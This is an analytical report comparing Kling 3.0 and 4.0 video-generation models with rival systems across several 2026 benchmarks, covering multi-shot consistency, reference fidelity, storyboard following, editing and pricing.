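*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems, including the text-to-video version of Kling 3.0. Its 286 scripts have 2 to 15 shots each, 7.7 on average, and also cover speech, music and sound effects. Seedance 2.0 again came first, with 75.92 out of 100. Kling scored 72.25, almost the same as Wan 2.7's 72.26.

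Both tests place Seedance 2.0 ahead overall and Kling among the better commercial models, but their results for consistency differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kling scored 0.856 for keeping the picture consistent between shots, the best of the five commercial systems, while Seedance 2.0 scored 0.808.

The results may disagree partly because Wei and colleagues average five qualities: the main subject, background, visual style, lighting and colours. Face recognition is only one part of the subject measure and has no separate score. A model that keeps lighting and colours steady but changes faces could score well on this average and badly on MSBench's face measure.

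The other possible reason, which also made Video 2.6's faces look steady, is that the researchers discard shots that don't match the script before they score consistency. Missing shots lower the overall score but not the consistency score. A system can therefore follow the script poorly and still score well on consistency. LongLive, a system for long continuous videos, scored 0.857 for consistency, slightly more than Kling, but only 58.59 overall. The test also doesn't score the timing of cuts, so it can't confirm that Kling times them accurately.

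Kling had the highest camera score of the commercial systems, 0.846 compared with 0.801 for Seedance 2.0. But three much weaker systems scored above 0.94, so this measure seems a poor guide to overall control. Kling and Seedance 2.0 were almost level on MSBench.

The clearest new weakness is layout, meaning where people and things are in the picture and which hand does what.

| Measure, higher is better | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
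|---|---|---|
| Layout within a shot | 0.609 | 0.822 |
| Layout across shots | 0.741 | 0.809 |
| Written text in the picture | 0.590 | 0.726 |
| Same voice across shots | 0.657 | 0.573 |

Kling ranked last of the five commercial systems for layout within a shot. In a conversation, a layout error could put Mike on the wrong side of the frame, so that he and Cindy seem to look in the same direction instead of at each other. Neither face recognition nor a check of the carriage walls would catch that mistake. Kling also ranked last for written text, which matters for a lipstick with a brand name on it.

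Kling did better at keeping voices consistent, and only one commercial system, HappyHorse, outperformed it. It was less accurate at speaking the scripted words. Transcripts of its speech contained about 68 errors for every 100 words of script, compared with 54 for Seedance 2.0. Some of those errors may come from the transcription software, but a creator should still listen to every line before accepting a clip.

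Kling's scores also appear inconsistent with its six-shot limit. About half of the scripts have at least eight shots. The overall score falls in proportion to the missing shots, so a system that stopped at six could score no more than about 55 on scripts with 11 to 15 shots. Kling scored 70.0 on those scripts, compared with 73.5 on scripts with up to four shots. Either the model can exceed six shots when given an ordinary prompt, or the researchers joined several clips. The researchers don't explain which.

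LTX-2.3, an open system, scored 72.63 overall, slightly higher than Kling, when it made each shot separately from its own still picture, although its consistency score was only 0.762. Animated stills also came close to HoloCine in the earlier comparison.

Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Wan models. Their ranking doesn't obviously favour Wan, since ByteDance's model came first. The ranking also correlated at 0.915 with one based on 1,200 comparisons by 30 experts.

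*FilmBench* (2026), a larger test from July, has 1,169 prompts based on clips from award-winning films, including 1,056 for multi-shot videos. Nine text-to-video models scored markedly lower on multi-shot prompts than on single-shot ones, and the drop was larger for weaker models. The abstract gives no scores for individual models, so it can't confirm or contradict the findings on Video 3.0. The project also supplied the camera-recognition software that Huang and colleagues used, so the camera scores in the two tests are not fully independent.

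## How closely do the models keep to the references they are given?

Kling's models reproduce the people and objects in reference pictures about as closely as the best rival systems do. They are slightly less reliable at giving each reference its proper role, and Video 3.0 Omni leaves out almost a quarter of the frames in a short storyboard. These findings come from four tests published between July and September 2026.

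### Three kinds of faithfulness

The train scene uses saved Elements for Mike and Cindy. Even so, the result can go wrong in three ways.

| Question | Example of a failure | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the subject match the reference? | Cindy has the same face in every shot, but it isn't the face in her Element | Entity Fidelity, Keyframe Fidelity |
| Does the subject match itself across shots? | Cindy's hair is longer when she returns at the sixth second | Attribute Consistency, Cross-Shot Editing Consistency |
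| Does each reference go to the right character? | Mike wears Cindy's coat | Binding Correctness, routing |

The MSBench scripts came without references, so that test could only measure whether subjects matched themselves.

Two shots can each match the reference fairly well without matching each other. For example, one may have the wrong nose and the other the wrong jaw. Software usually measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two pictures. If two shots each have a similarity of s to the reference, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2s² − 1, which is 0.28 when s is 0.8.

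### Resemblance to the reference pictures

*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 prompts, each with three reference inputs. Some prompts use several views of one person, some combine people with an object or a place, and others give several people or objects different roles. Only about 30% of the prompts specify more than one shot.

The paper calls the model "Kling 3.0" without naming the variant. It was probably Omni, because the researchers supplied separate reference images and, in an extra test, reference videos. Kling lists both kinds of input only for Omni. Four of the twelve authors belong to the Kling Team, although the paper ranks ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 first overall.

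The main measure of resemblance, Entity Fidelity, works in four steps:

1. Software samples 32 frames from the clip and finds the people and objects in them.
2. It compares each one with its reference, using the closest view if there are several. For real people, the face counts for 60% of the score and the body for 40% when both are visible.
3. It averages the results and deducts up to 30% if the resemblance fluctuates or fades during the clip.
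4. An AI judge looks for subjects that seem pasted into the scene and lowers the score if it finds any.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores Detail Preservation and Binding Correctness from 1 to 5. Detail Preservation covers features such as hairstyles, clothing, logos and furniture, while Binding Correctness covers who wears, holds and does what.

| System | Prompts scored | Entity Fidelity | Detail Preservation | Binding Correctness |
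|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 300 | 0.616 | 4.800 | 4.518 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 282 | 0.610 | 4.850 | 4.636 |
| Gemini-Omni | 245 | 0.597 | 4.437 | 4.629 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 300 | 0.595 | 4.850 | 4.574 |
| Wan 2.7 | 300 | 0.566 | 4.797 | 4.511 |

Kling has the highest visual similarity, but it is effectively tied with Seedance 2.0. Its lead is less than 0.006, and the average Entity Fidelity score varied by about that much when the researchers repeated the judging five times on 60 samples. Kling is also close to the leaders on fine details.

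Resemblance to the references fell as prompts included more people or objects. Across all systems, average Entity Fidelity was 0.693 for several views of one person and 0.575 for several people or objects with different roles. Almost all of the drop was in the scores for people, while those for objects and backgrounds stayed between 0.65 and 0.68. Part of the drop may be a measurement problem, since scenes with several people contain more profiles, small faces and hidden bodies. Kling stayed among the leading systems in all three groups.

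The extra test added video and voice references to 50 prompts. Kling scored 0.606 for Entity Fidelity, just below Seedance 2.0 at 0.614. It was much further behind on resemblance to the supplied voice, scoring 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.69 for Seedance 2.0.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite order when they tested, without reference recordings, whether voices stayed the same between shots. Both results can be right, because Mike could keep one voice throughout the train scene without sounding like the recording in his Element.

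### Why two rivals had smaller samples

Safety filters prevented Zhang and colleagues from scoring Seedance 2.0 on 18 prompts and Gemini-Omni on 55. The averages leave these prompts out, so each system's score covers a slightly different set.

Seedance 2.0's 18 missing clips could have changed which model came first. If they had averaged 0.70 for Entity Fidelity, which is close to the overall average for prompts with a single person, Seedance 2.0 would have tied with Kling. It may therefore have lost first place because its filter blocked easy prompts, but if the blocked prompts were hard, its score is too high.

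Counting every missing clip as zero would lower Seedance 2.0 to 0.574 and Gemini-Omni to 0.487. Those scores matter to a creator who needs a usable clip from every prompt, but they reflect the strictness of a filter as well as the quality of the model.

The researchers based the overall ranking only on prompts that every system had completed. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes any kinds of prompt that the filters tend to block. Seedance 2.0 came first and Gemini-Omni second, with Kling and HappyHorse close behind.

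### How rigid copying can raise a score

Measured similarity to a reference is highest when nothing has changed. Suppose Cindy's reference is a front-facing studio portrait, but in the train scene she has to look out of the window, turn and speak, lit from one side. The new angle, lighting and expression all lower the similarity, even if any viewer would recognise her.

A model could get a higher score by pasting the reference portrait over the carriage, because the face would be nearly identical. But the face would have studio lighting and a visible outline, and it might slide across the background when the camera moved. The shot would be worse because nothing about her would be adapted to the scene.

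Entity Fidelity reduces this advantage by multiplying the similarity score by a naturalness score between 0 and 1, which measures how naturally the subject fits into the scene. For example, a pasted portrait with a similarity of 0.85 and a naturalness of 0.6 would score 0.51, lower than a natural shot with a similarity of 0.62 and a naturalness of 1.

The adjustment dropped SkyReels-V3, an open system, from fifth to eighth because its subjects often looked pasted in. In one example, SkyReels-V3 also turned several views of the same person into different people. Kling's score already includes the adjustment, so obvious pasting doesn't explain its high position. However, the deduction covers only a cut-out appearance, so a model that copied Cindy's smile into a sad scene could avoid it if the lighting and edges looked natural.

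### Giving each reference the right role

Kling ranked fourth of the eight systems for Binding Correctness, with a score of 4.518. The judge normally gives 5 points for a correct assignment, 3 for a partly correct one and 1 for a wrong one. If none were completely wrong, roughly three-quarters of Kling's assignments would be fully correct, compared with a little over four-fifths of Seedance 2.0's.

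This measure doesn't cover sound. Kling scored 4.88 out of 5 on a separate check of whether the right person speaks, third among the six systems that generate audio. All six scored at least 4.83, so swapped speakers seem to be a smaller problem than swapped clothes, objects or actions.

*OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested Video 3.0 Omni and ten other models. Its 813 cases leave the important visual information out of the prompt, so a model has to get it from the reference. In one kind of task, the model is given a picture of several people and has to use only one of them. In another, it has to apply a feature from one reference to a subject from a different one.

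The routing score measures whether a model assigns a feature to the wrong target or copies something the prompt didn't ask for. If the prompt asks for Cindy to wear a coat from a photograph of another woman, the model should put the coat on Cindy without copying the other woman's face. An AI judge rates each requirement as failed, partly met or fully met, and the researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

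| Score out of 100 | Video 3.0 Omni | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: a person, object or place | 76.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Multi-content: several references combined | 76.0 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Routing in multi-content tasks | 91.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Narrative: storyboards, stories and next shots | 68.6 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| Added instructions in narrative tasks | 65.9 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
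| Style | 55.9 | 63.7 | 66.2 |
| Overall | 68.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 |

Omni came sixth overall. It was close to the leaders at combining several references, though its routing score was a few points lower. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Kling reproduces references well but makes slightly more mistakes when assigning them.

Omni showed a larger weakness in narrative tasks, which give the model a storyboard, a video whose story it should follow, or the shot before the new one. It scored 87.3 for routing in these tasks but only 65.9 for carrying out the rest of the instructions. A creator who supplies Mike's close-up and asks for Cindy's reply should therefore check what happens in the new shot as well as who appears in it.

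Omni's lowest result was for style. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists style references as unsupported in Omni, but Kling advises that a reference image can guide style, so the model may accept such an image without using it well. *Seedance 2.0* also scored Omni below Video O1 for following instructions with subject images.

The overall and task scores give equal weight to fidelity, following instructions and picture quality, so they don't measure resemblance alone. Three people rated a sample of 100 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the software's fidelity scores and 0.74 with its instruction scores. That is good agreement for this kind of test, but gaps of one or two points between models mean little.

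### Following a storyboard

A storyboard frame is a stricter reference than a character portrait because the frame itself should appear at a particular point in the clip. *KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 386 cases, each containing 3, 6, 9 or 12 frames in a fixed order. Most cases have several shots, but some are single takes.

The researchers ran each case with two prompts. A minimal prompt gives the frame order, a short synopsis, the video's length and whether it should have cuts. A segment-specific prompt also describes the action, camera and timing of each segment. Six of the paper's 21 authors belong to the Kling Team.

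The table shows results for videos of up to 10 seconds, using 115 cases that six systems completed. The researchers named the measures themselves.

| Measure | Video 3.0 Omni | Seedance 2.0 | Gemini-Omni-Flash | LTX-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyframe Fidelity | 0.665 | 0.807 | 0.483 | 0.855 |
| Temporal Organization | 0.805 | 0.859 | 0.807 | 0.899 |
| Video Quality | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.861 | 0.557 |
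| Spatiotemporal Coherence | 0.876 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.680 |
| Instruction Adherence | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.721 |
| AV Coordination (sound and picture) | 0.598 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.570 |
| Overall | 0.738 | 0.807 | 0.744 | 0.659 |

Omni's main problem was leaving out reference frames. With segment-specific prompts, it showed 77.8% of them in the expected part of the video, compared with 96.1% for Seedance 2.0. When the frames did appear, Omni usually kept them in order. Its order score of 0.959 means that about 96% of all possible pairs of frames were in the correct order.

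With those prompts, it also had the lowest score of the four commercial systems for how long each frame stayed on screen. The score drops when frames flash past or freeze. A storyboard picture can therefore appear accurately but too briefly for the audience to take it in.

Characters and objects stayed consistent, with Attribute Consistency, one part of Spatiotemporal Coherence, at 0.943 for Omni and 0.967 for Seedance 2.0. Gemini-Omni-Flash scored 0.940 even though it reproduced only 62.3% of the frames. According to Tang and colleagues, it tends to restage the pictures, changing the layout and sometimes the characters' appearance, and then keeps its own version consistent.

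LTX-2.3, by contrast, followed the pictures more closely than any other system, but it often joined them with abrupt, slideshow-like changes or made people melt from one pose into the next. This is rigid copying again, in time rather than space, because each storyboard picture looks right but the movement between them doesn't.

Some systems accept only one image, so the researchers gave them the storyboard frames as a single grid. Four open systems, including HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan 2.2, had not learned to treat the panels as successive moments and often produced a nearly still video of the whole grid. The researchers did not find this failure in Omni or the other commercial systems.

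The paper describes giving separate images to models that accept more than one. Kling's published limit for Omni is seven images, so it is unclear how Omni received storyboards with nine or twelve images.

### Longer videos made in agent mode

For videos of 10 to 45 seconds, the researchers tested only Omni and Seedance 2.0. They used each company's agent mode, in which software generates the video in several passes. Omni's results depended heavily on the prompt.

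| Measure | Omni, segment-specific | Seedance 2.0, segment-specific | Omni, minimal | Seedance 2.0, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit Rate (frames that appear) | 0.876 | 0.741 | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Keyframe Similarity | 0.707 | 0.472 | 0.344 | 0.440 |
| Keyframe Order Consistency | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Attribute Consistency | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.929 |

Omni reproduced the storyboard much better than Seedance 2.0 when given a description of every shot. When given only a short synopsis, it left out almost half of the frames, though its characters stayed nearly as consistent. A creator who writes only a synopsis could therefore get a smooth, coherent video that skips much of the plan, so describing each shot is well worth the effort.

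Even with detailed prompts, Omni scored lower than Seedance 2.0 for putting frames at the right time (0.602 versus 0.718) and for following the audio instructions (0.491 versus 0.811).

These scores cover the planning software as well as the video model. They also don't show how Omni handles a 15-second storyboard in a single run, because the researchers sent everything over 10 seconds to agent mode.

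### Editing a subject across existing cuts

Changing a person's jacket in finished footage raises the same questions. The new jacket has to look the same in every shot and stay on the right person, and the rest of the footage has to stay unchanged. In *Thinking on Shots*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on 25 multi-shot videos, each about a minute long. They call Omni "Kling o3".

An AI judge gave each result three scores out of 100. Cross-Shot Editing Consistency measures whether the edited subject looks the same across shots. Multi-Instruction Decoupling measures whether each instruction affects only its target, and Zero-Destruction on Spatiotemporal Structure measures whether the rest of the video stays intact.

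| System | Cross-Shot Editing Consistency | Multi-Instruction Decoupling | Zero-Destruction on Spatiotemporal Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling O3 | 70.0 | 72.6 | 69.1 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 74.7 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| MMLVE-Agent, the researchers' system | 84.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |

Kling's scores varied widely around their averages. Its safety filter blocked two videos, and consistency scores for the other 23 ranged from 0 to 100. Eleven videos scored at least 80 and eight scored below 60. Scores on the other two measures ranged from 30 to 100 and from 8 to 100.

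Kling made other mistakes besides inconsistent clothing. In one video, it added a Christmas hat to a skeleton but left it out of a later shot. In another, when told to make a sponge blue, it also turned a sheet of white paper blue. It kept the shots in their original order in 15 of the 23 videos, but it moved or replaced whole shots in several others.

With so few videos, one bad result can shift the average a lot. Of the 22 videos that both Kling and Seedance 2.0 completed, Seedance 2.0 was more consistent in 13 and Kling in eight, with one tie. More than half of the gap between their average scores comes from one video, in which the prompt asked for a clear glass to become green and frosted. Seedance 2.0 scored 91 on it and Kling scored 0.

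People also saw less difference between Kling and Seedance 2.0 than the AI judge did. Nine experts produced 45 rankings of the edited videos, with 1 as the best position. Kling averaged 2.63 and Seedance 2.0 averaged 2.67, though Kling came first more often, in 17.1% of its rankings compared with 4.7%. The experts clearly preferred the researchers' own system, which averaged 1.36.

The researchers tested the commercial models in a way that put them at a disadvantage. They divided each video into pieces of equal length and applied all the instructions to every piece. A piece without the skeleton still came with an instruction to give it a hat, which encouraged the model to add one. Nothing carried the first hat's appearance into the next piece either.

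MMLVE-Agent instead divides the video at its cuts and edits only the shots that contain the subject. It gives the editor a picture of the subject before and after the change, and repeats the edit if a check fails. It uses HappyHorse to make the edits, but scored 10 points higher on consistency than HappyHorse alone. Wu and colleagues did not try the method with Kling, but a creator can follow its main steps by hand by editing one shot at a time, leaving out instructions that don't apply, and attaching the same picture of the new jacket to each edit.

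## How do the 3.0 models compare with earlier and later Kling versions?

The 3.0 models added several features that neither Video 2.6 nor Video O1 offered, most importantly the ability to change shots on request. There is less evidence that they also keep people and objects more consistent. ByteDance's ratings show a modest gain from Video 2.6 to Video 3.0 and no clear gain from Video O1 to Video 3.0 Omni. Kling 4.0 doubled the maximum clip length and accepts about twice as many references, but it has not yet been measured directly against the 3.0 models.

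### Sound in one model, references in the other

In December 2025, Kling users had to choose between a model that generated sound and one that accepted references. Video 2.6 generated video and sound together in clips of up to ten seconds, with speech in Chinese and English, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). Video O1 accepted Elements, reference images and reference videos, but its clips were silent.

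Video 2.6 could have generated Mike and Cindy's dialogue on the train, but its only visual reference for the characters would have been a start frame. O1 would have accepted several pictures of each character as an Element, but it could not have generated their speech. Kling lists multi-shot generation as unsupported in both models.

| | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 | Video O1 | Video 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
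| Multi-shot generation | No | Up to six shots | No | Up to six shots |
| Longest clip | 10 s | 15 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| Free choice of length | No | From 3 s | From 3 s | From 3 s |
| Elements | Not with a start frame | Up to three, with a start frame | From images | From images or a short video |
| A video to work from | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes, 3–10 s |
| Sound | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the user supplies a video to work from |
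| Voices | Chinese and English | Five languages, plus dialects and accents | None | An Element can have its own voice |

Video 3.0 therefore gained Elements from the Omni line, and Omni gained sound from the Video line. Multi-shot generation was new to both and greatly improved Video 3.0's results. On MSBench, Huang and colleagues scored Video 3.0 about 20 points above Video 2.6 overall, on both four-second and eight-second scripts.

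### ByteDance's ratings of Video 2.6 and Video 3.0

ByteDance published scores for both models in the *Seedance 2.0* paper in April 2026. Its test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, covers videos made from text, a start image or references. Most scores run from 1 to 5, and ByteDance counts a video as usable on a given quality if it scores at least 3.

The team worked with media professionals on the test and brought in evaluators from advertising and game production. Experts judged subjective qualities such as aesthetics without knowing which model had made each video, while software measured objective ones such as motion stability. The paper is unclear about whether people or software scored prompt following, the measure that matters most here.

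ByteDance, which designed the test, also sells Seedance 2.0, a rival to Kling that came first on every overall measure for videos made from text or a start image. This is a good reason to be careful with the gap between Seedance and Kling. The comparison between the two Kling models is less affected, although ByteDance might still prefer results that show little improvement in its newest competitor.

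The small categories are a bigger concern. In text-to-video, the score for following combined shot instructions fell from 2.71 to 2.57. These scores match 19/7 and 18/7, and the other scores in the category also fit multiples of 1/7, so the category almost certainly contains seven videos per model. If so, the decline is one point on one video. The video counts in this table come from the same kind of calculation.

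| Prompt following, from 1 to 5 | Videos per model | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From text** | | | |
| Combined shot instructions | 7 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| Editing rhythm | 14 | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| Long script | 7 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| Special camera shots | 13 | 2.00 | 2.62 |
| All categories | 326 | 2.39 | 2.78 |
| **From a start image** | | | |
| Combined shot instructions | 14 or 15 | 2.43 | 2.93 |
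| 15-second scripts | 15 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| Advanced camera movement | 7 | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| Difficult shots and special techniques | 8 | 3.38 | 2.38 |
| All categories | About 274 | 2.55 | 2.78 |

Scores for combined shot instructions fell slightly with text and rose by half a point with a start image, where there were twice as many videos. Together, these results give no reason to think that Video 3.0 got worse at following such instructions. It is also unclear how much this category has to do with cuts, because the paper groups it with camera work and some prompts may ask for several camera movements within one take.

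Scores rose more on 15-second scripts, by a total of 13 points over 15 videos, or nearly a point each. This brings the average up to ByteDance's threshold for a usable video. Some of the gain must come from length, because Video 2.6 stopped at ten seconds and could not have fitted a 15-second script into a single run at the requested pace. A creator with a 15-second scene benefits either way, but the score doesn't isolate how well the two models understand a script.

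Video 3.0 lost a full point on difficult shots, its worst result in the table. With eight videos per model, this could be partly luck, but it fits the weak camera control that Huang and colleagues measured. The newer model may not be better at unusual camera techniques when working from a start image, so people who rely on such shots would benefit from testing them first.

### Keeping the start image

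Kling AI promises better subject consistency in Video 3.0 specifically for clips that begin with an image. ByteDance's tests modestly support this. The average score ByteDance gave for preserving the start image rose from 2.98 to 3.18, and the share of usable videos rose from 81% to 91%. With more than 270 videos per model, these gains are unlikely to be chance. On the 15-second scripts alone, the average rose only from 2.73 to 2.87, a difference of two points in total across 15 videos.

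Preserving a start image is a narrower task than keeping a character consistent across several shots. The score can show whether the model preserved a side view of Mike and Cindy, but not whether Mike's face in the third shot matches his face in the fifth.

Under ByteDance's framework, evaluators are also meant to check for errors in shot logic, such as a camera that crosses to the wrong side of a conversation. The published tables have no separate score for this, although it is close to what creators of dialogue scenes want to know.

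### Speech improved more than picture

The sound ratings support Kling's list of new languages. Video 2.6 supported only Chinese and English, and in clips made from a start image it got the minimum score of 1.00 for following spoken instructions in both Japanese and Korean. Video 3.0 scored 2.50 and 3.25, respectively. Spanish rose from 1.57 to 3.00. Each language had only seven or eight clips, but changes this large don't need a large sample to be detected. Portuguese, which isn't on Kling's list, improved slightly more than Spanish, from 1.38 to 3.00.

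In videos generated from text, the match between sound and picture rose from 2.36 to 2.93 for Chinese conversations between several people. But the quality of singing and rap fell from 3.14 to 2.71, and the quality of background sound fell from 2.78 to 2.33. Adding a background track in editing would cover the weaker background sound in a scene like the one on the train.

The tables need some caution because Video 2.6 scores 0.56 for following instructions about animal sounds, on a scale that supposedly starts at 1. Either some clips received a zero, perhaps because they had no usable sound, or the table contains a mistake.

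### Does Omni keep subjects better than O1?

Kling AI claims a "significant improvement in element consistency" over O1. It supports the claim with finished examples but no scores. ByteDance tested both models with references, and its results don't confirm the improvement.

The paper scores task following (whether the model did what the user asked with the reference) from 1 to 3 and reference alignment (how closely the result resembles the reference) from 1 to 5. For subjects shown in images, O1 scored higher on both.

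| ByteDance's ratings | Scale | Video O1 | Video 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject images: task following | 1–3 | 2.71 | 2.50 |
| Subject images: resemblance to the reference | 1–5 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| Copying movement from a video: resemblance | 1–5 | 1.68 | 1.97 |
| Copying movement from a video: first frame preserved | 1–5 | 3.46 | 4.31 |
| Video editing: task following | 1–3 | 2.29 | 2.24 |
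| Video editing: resemblance to the reference | 1–5 | 3.03 | 2.71 |
| Video editing: rest of the video left intact | 1–5 | 2.78 | 3.09 |
| All reference tasks: task following | 1–3 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| All reference tasks: resemblance to the reference | 1–5 | 2.32 | 2.37 |

In the subject-image test, O1 and Omni differed most clearly in task following, where 74% of O1's videos and 50% of Omni's got full marks. O1's figures are consistent with a sample of 38 videos, and Omni's sample may have been smaller. At that size, a gap of 24 percentage points is about two standard errors, which is only suggestive. The gap in resemblance, 0.16 points on a five-point scale, could easily be due to chance.

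ByteDance's rating for Omni's motion quality across the reference tasks barely changed, from 2.30 to 2.36. Livelier clips can lower resemblance, but with so little change in movement, that probably doesn't explain Omni's result.

Omni's small lead over O1 across all reference tasks doesn't settle the matter in Kling's favour either, because the two averages cover different tasks. O1's average includes tasks based on a style reference, where it scored only 1.84 for resemblance. ByteDance treated those tasks as unsupported in Omni and excluded them from Omni's average. Omni's average includes subjects supplied as video or as an image with a voice recording, which ByteDance lists as unsupported in O1.

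A more consistent pattern is that Omni preserves existing footage better than O1. It changed less of a video that the user wanted to edit, and it kept a supplied first frame almost unchanged when copying movement from another clip. It scored 4.31 on this, compared with 2.71 for Seedance 2.0, though the movement after the first frame was weaker, according to the paper. Omni may therefore suit a creator who wants to keep the opening picture intact better than one who wants a convincing dance copied from a reference video.

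Omni scored no better for resemblance when subjects were supplied as video (2.50) than as images (2.55). These scores don't support Kling's recommendation of video Elements as its most consistent kind of reference, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the cases differed and ByteDance may have supplied the videos without saving them as Elements.

On present evidence, the reasons to choose Omni over O1 are the features it added: cuts, sound, voices, longer clips and characters built from video. For a silent single take with one product in it, these ratings give no reason to expect a closer match from Omni. They don't cover resemblance across several shots, and O1 couldn't generate several shots from text.

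### Upgrades after the February launch

Kling AI changed the 3.0 models after ByteDance rated them. At launch, Omni offered only 720p and 1080p. Kling AI added 4K output to the series on 23 April. The release history linked from Kling AI's *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026) also lists features for teams and a major launch of Motion Control for Video 3.0. Motion Control transfers movement from a reference video to a character in a picture. The faster 3.0 Turbo model followed in June.

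Of these, 4K is the most obviously relevant to a scene with cuts. In a wide shot, a face that takes up a twentieth of the picture's height is 54 pixels tall at 1080p and 108 pixels tall at 4K. The extra pixels could show features that identify Cindy before her first close-up, but the model may still get those features wrong, and a sharper picture can make a wrong nose easier to spot. The tests in the *Seedance 2.0* paper predate the upgrade or coincide with it, so they can't be used to tell whether it helped.

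The titles of these releases don't suggest any change to the number of shots, the length of clips or how Elements work. Those limits did not change until the next model.

### What Kling 4.0 changed

Kling announced version 4.0 on 28 September 2026 and opened a lighter version, 4.0 Flash, to some of its top annual subscribers the same day. The full model followed on 15 October. Access for developers opened on 21 October, according to *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* (温, 2026).

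| Limit | 3.0 models | Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip in one run | 15 s | 30 s |
| Longest clip with extensions | No figure given | 2 minutes, announced for later |
| References in one run | Omni: seven images and Elements, or four with a video | 15 in total |
| Images | Up to seven | Up to ten |
| Videos | One | Up to five |
| Elements | Up to seven | Up to seven |
| Pictures fixed at points in the clip | Start and end frames | Up to ten keyframes |
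| Highest resolution | 4K since April | 1080p at launch, 4K announced |

The 15 references can also include voices, according to 杨. Since users can combine voices with videos, 4.0 may have removed Omni's restriction on generating sound when the user supplies a video.

The longer clip helps most with conversations that used to need a join. The 40-second talk between Grace and Alan on the sofa takes at least three runs in the 3.0 models and two in Kling 4.0, which removes one of the two joins where the room or the background noise could change. Extending a clip to two minutes would avoid separate scenes, but both 杨 and Yang Chen describe two minutes as a limit reached through repeated extensions. If each extension builds on the previous footage, small errors could still accumulate, as Lai and colleagues described.

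Keyframes address a different weakness. A start frame determines little beyond the first shot. With ten keyframes, the creator of the train scene could supply a picture for each of the five shots, including the wall behind Mike and the window behind Cindy. The creator could also compare the faces across these pictures before paying for any video.

The model might not cut cleanly from one keyframe to the next. Keyframes can equally serve as points along one continuous movement, so it might gradually turn Cindy's close-up into Mike's. Tang and colleagues also found that Omni left out more than a fifth of the storyboard frames in short videos, even with detailed prompts. They didn't test 4.0, so a creator should check that every keyframe appears and that the video cuts between them.

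The other additions include an extra-wide picture format and prompts of up to 8,000 tokens (the pieces of words a model divides text into). Yang Chen and 杨 don't give a new maximum number of shots. If the limit were still six, a 30-second scene that used all six would average five seconds a shot, which suits dialogue better than fast action.

Kling 4.0 costs more per second than the 3.0 models did at launch. 数字生命卡兹克 reports that it costs 450 credits for 30 seconds at 1080p, or 15 credits a second, compared with 12 for Video 3.0 with sound. At that rate, the train scene would cost 150 credits instead of 120. Flash costs 120 credits for 20 seconds at 720p, or 6 a second.

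### What testers saw in Kling 4.0

The early reviews focus on movement, as did Kling's marketing. 数字生命卡兹克 found movement clearly better in 4.0 than in the previous generation, especially in complicated fights. This is an experienced user's overall impression, not a side-by-side test of the same prompts. Most of the examples are single takes, including a city chase and a circus scene that each run for up to 30 seconds. The reviewer also praised how the model moved between four pictures supplied as keyframes, which is better evidence of smooth transitions than of how it handles cuts.

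In another early test, the Chinese technology outlet Chaping asked for a fight in an underground train, one young man against four, and found no fault with the consistency of the faces. When the reviewer drew a stick figure to show a jumping attack, the model produced a film scene with a stick figure as the hero. The reviewer fixed this by telling the model to leave out anything resembling a stick figure. As with Omni, users need to explain what the model should take from a reference picture.

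In *实测可灵4.0*, 李 (2026) got a less flattering result from Kling 4.0 when trying to recreate the drum dance from *House of Flying Daggers* in one 15-second clip, with reference pictures for the dancer and the ring of drums. The dancer was supposed to strike the drums with the ends of her long sleeves, but she kept using her hands, and in some versions the drums moved by themselves. Even after seven or eight prompt revisions, the model couldn't produce a clip in which she used her sleeves throughout. It did better with a solo dance based on *Singin' in the Rain*, where the first attempt looked best.

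李 points out that the test had no professional shot-by-shot plan and that the original film relied on editing and effects. A fairer test might have used short shots of single drumbeats. Even so, the longer clip and extra references didn't prevent the failure, and repeating an instruction more firmly didn't make the model follow it.

Filmmakers who used 4.0 before or around its release were more enthusiastic. 杨 quotes John Adams and Diane Shorthouse, co-founders of Evolutionary Films, who praised its camera movement and consistency among several characters. The article reads like launch publicity and gives no count of failed attempts.

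### A first measurement of Kling 4.0 with cuts

*ClayBench* (Kwan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether a rough 3D animation helps Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 follow complicated instructions. An AI coding agent first builds an untextured version of the scene, which animators call clay, and the video model then uses it as a guide for positions, movement and timing. Kling 4.0 accepts such animations as reference videos.

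Fifty of the 200 cases are 15 seconds long and have three shots, with cuts at 5 and 10 seconds. The researchers prepared an opening image for every shot. Two AI judges checked the results. One group of checks covers the timing of the cuts, the identity of people across them, the layout after each cut and the continuity of actions. Another covers the events specific to each scene. The overall score also includes general checks, such as whether the picture is clear and the physics plausible.

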